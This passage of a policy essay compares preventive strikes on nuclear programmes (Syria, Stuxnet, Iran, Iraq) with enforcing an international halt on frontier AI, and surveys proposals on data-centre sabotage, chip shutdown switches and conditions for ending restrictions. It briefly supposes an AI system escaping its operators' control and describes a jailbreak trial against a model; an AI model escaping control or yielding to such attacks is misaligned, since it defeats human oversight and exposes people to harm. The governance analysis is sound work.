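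The strongest example in favor of using force comes from Syria. On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Al Kibar in the eastern desert, which US intelligence identified as a nearly finished reactor built with North Korean help. Syria denied that the building was a reactor, cleared the site and put up another building there. It allowed inspectors one visit, in 2008. It did not retaliate, and there is no public evidence that it tried to rebuild the reactor. Israel did not acknowledge the attack until 2018, which helped Bashar al-Assad avoid admitting a defeat he might have felt obliged to avenge.

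Analysts still dispute how close Syria was to a weapon, because nobody has publicly identified a plant where it could have extracted plutonium from the reactor's fuel. Nobody can tell how long Syria would have held back either, because civil war began there in 2011.

Stuxnet, malicious software that the United States and Israel reportedly developed, damaged about 1,000 of Iran's roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz in 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them within months, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. Estimates of the delay to Iran's nuclear program range from almost none to about two years. The software also spread to computers far outside Iran, which its makers presumably did not want.

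Iran then expanded its own cyber forces. US officials blamed Iran for attacks on American banks' websites and for a 2012 attack that wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. If those attacks were retaliation for Stuxnet, sabotage of one nuclear plant had spread the dispute to banking and oil. Iran had other grievances at the time, including sanctions, so the link to Stuxnet is plausible but unproven.

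In June 2025 the attackers used open force. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites and killing commanders and scientists on June 13, two days before a planned round of talks between Iran and the United States. On June 22, American aircraft and missiles hit Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Iran fired missiles at Israel and, after giving warning, at a US base in Qatar. A ceasefire began on June 24.

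The attacks wrecked much of Iran's enrichment equipment. American estimates of the delay ranged from a few months to two years. Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. UN sanctions returned in September 2025, and in November Iran declared void an agreement to resume inspections.

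On 28 February 2026, days after another round of talks, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on a much larger scale and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired on Israel and on Gulf states that host American forces, and severely disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Its drones also damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. A ceasefire in April did not settle what would happen to Iran's enriched uranium.

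US intelligence had judged in March 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon. Supporters of the attacks say Iran was close enough to make waiting reckless. Critics say the attacks gave Iran's leaders a stronger reason to want a bomb and left inspectors less able to tell whether the country was building one.

Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet and the 2025 strikes as precedents for Protective Actions, along with the American and British bombing of Iraq in December 1998 for obstructing UN inspectors. These cases show that states will use sabotage and force, but not necessarily that doing so works. The inspectors left Iraq before the 1998 bombing and did not return for four years. By then Iraq had no active nuclear weapons programme, but outsiders had lost their best way to confirm this, and the United States invaded in 2003 partly over weapons Iraq did not have.

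### Where the comparison with AI fails

The states that attacked nuclear programs chose targets that had no nuclear weapons and could not do them unbearable harm. The United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor in 1994 but held back, partly because North Korean artillery could have killed enormous numbers of people in Seoul. Because governments carry out the attacks they expect to get away with, the record makes preventive attacks look safer than an attack on China or the United States would be. The nuclear cases are a better guide to what might happen to a smaller country outside a US–China agreement.

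Destroying a data centre also has a different effect from destroying a reactor, because developers can keep copies of a model's weights in many places and resume training elsewhere, as long as they have chips. Replacing the chips may be much harder for a country the coalition refuses to supply. An attack would therefore set back an isolated state for far longer than one with its own chip factories, such as China. In either case, the attack could not destroy the research the project had already produced.

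Unlike a nuclear reactor in the desert, a data centre may run hospitals' records and banks' payments alongside a forbidden project. The strikes on Amazon's sites disrupted online services for businesses with no part in the war. Rendall and colleagues worry that an AI race could help turn a crisis over Taiwan into a war, because most of the world's advanced chips come from there.

The greatest difference between nuclear weapons and AI is the consequence of failing to stop a program. A country that gets a nuclear weapon despite an attack can still be deterred from using it. Advocates of a halt think a failure to prevent superintelligence could never be corrected. Anyone who accepts that has reason to risk a war that would have been absurd over a research reactor in Iraq, so the quality of the evidence matters much more.

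### What might keep a conflict limited

A target could have less reason to resist if the restrictions also applied to the enforcers. The United States has nuclear weapons and Israel almost certainly does, so the attackers in each of these cases were denying others weapons that they kept themselves. Scher and colleagues' draft would also bind the United States and China, but a country under pressure would have to trust inspections that those two largely control.

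Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states agree not to fortify their largest data centres, so that the centres remain vulnerable to sabotage. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar limit in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which restricted defences against nuclear missiles and lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

Both groups also mention switches that would let one power shut down the other's AI chips. Using a switch is far less likely to start a war than firing a missile. But each government would have to trust the other never to use it in a dispute over tariffs, and believe that no hacker could use it.

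Taking milder steps first gives a target the chance to back down before anyone is hurt. It also gives the target time to move chips and copy files, which is why the draft agreement lets members skip steps in an emergency. But a government that fears superintelligence may treat almost anything as an emergency. The attacks on Iran came just before one round of talks and just after another, which is likely to make future targets doubt that negotiating protects them.

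Communication can help even during a fight. Iran gave a warning before it fired at the base in Qatar, which allowed it to retaliate publicly without killing any Americans, and the ceasefire followed the next day. The planned US–China channel for AI incidents would be most useful if a government could quickly explain, for example, that an attack on a data centre had come from a criminal group, or from an AI system that had escaped its operators' control. The other side might not believe the explanation, so the channel would work better if the two governments had also agreed on ways to check such explanations.

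### When the restrictions should end

A target has little reason to comply if it expects the restrictions to stay in place whatever it does. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN resolutions linked the lifting of the oil embargo on Iraq to disarmament. In 1997 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said that the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. After that, Iraq had less to gain from cooperating with inspectors.

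Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions for lifting the restrictions of an AI halt. These include years of success in solving AI alignment problems (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend), expert consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious global project to develop AI. They leave the details open and say the halt might last decades.

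*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a workshop paper presented in July, assumes that China and the NATO countries have agreed to limit the computing power used to train AI, and that none of them can shut down another's chips. Members would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Finke surveyed earlier treaties, including those on nuclear weapons, warships and the ozone layer, and found none that set specific conditions for ending the whole agreement.

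Finke rates possible conditions on four qualities, which he ranks from most to least important: accuracy (the condition is met only when the danger has really fallen), sovereignty (states can leave if they change their minds), verifiability (everyone can tell whether the condition has been met) and precedent (similar conditions have worked before).

| Condition for easing the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
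|---|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Members agree on conditions later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

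These are one researcher's judgements, and some are debatable. Finke gives a condition based on incidents a high mark for verifiability, but acknowledges that it can be unclear whether an AI system or its user caused the harm. Someone who wanted to prolong the restrictions could also stage an incident.

Progress in safety is the only condition for lifting restrictions with high accuracy, but it is hard to turn into a test. A treaty could require a model that nobody can trick into producing harmful material. In a trial that Finke describes, testers with a financial incentive spent 3,000 hours attacking a model, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that had accepted the first result would have lifted its restrictions too early.

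Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The agreement would last five years, and a new organisation would use that time to propose conditions covering loss of control, misuse and harm to society. If members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. Finke acknowledges that developers who expect the limits to lapse on a fixed date can spend the last years preparing to race. A member that wanted to race might also reject every proposed condition and refuse an extension.

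He would let a member leave after extraordinary events with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build. He is thinking of a country outside the agreement suddenly getting enough chips to catch up, and he would leave the clause out if no such country existed. Scher and colleagues require 12 months' notice. A departing state would also have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and other members could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence. These terms would deter casual withdrawals, but a government that had already decided to race would have little reason to give notice.
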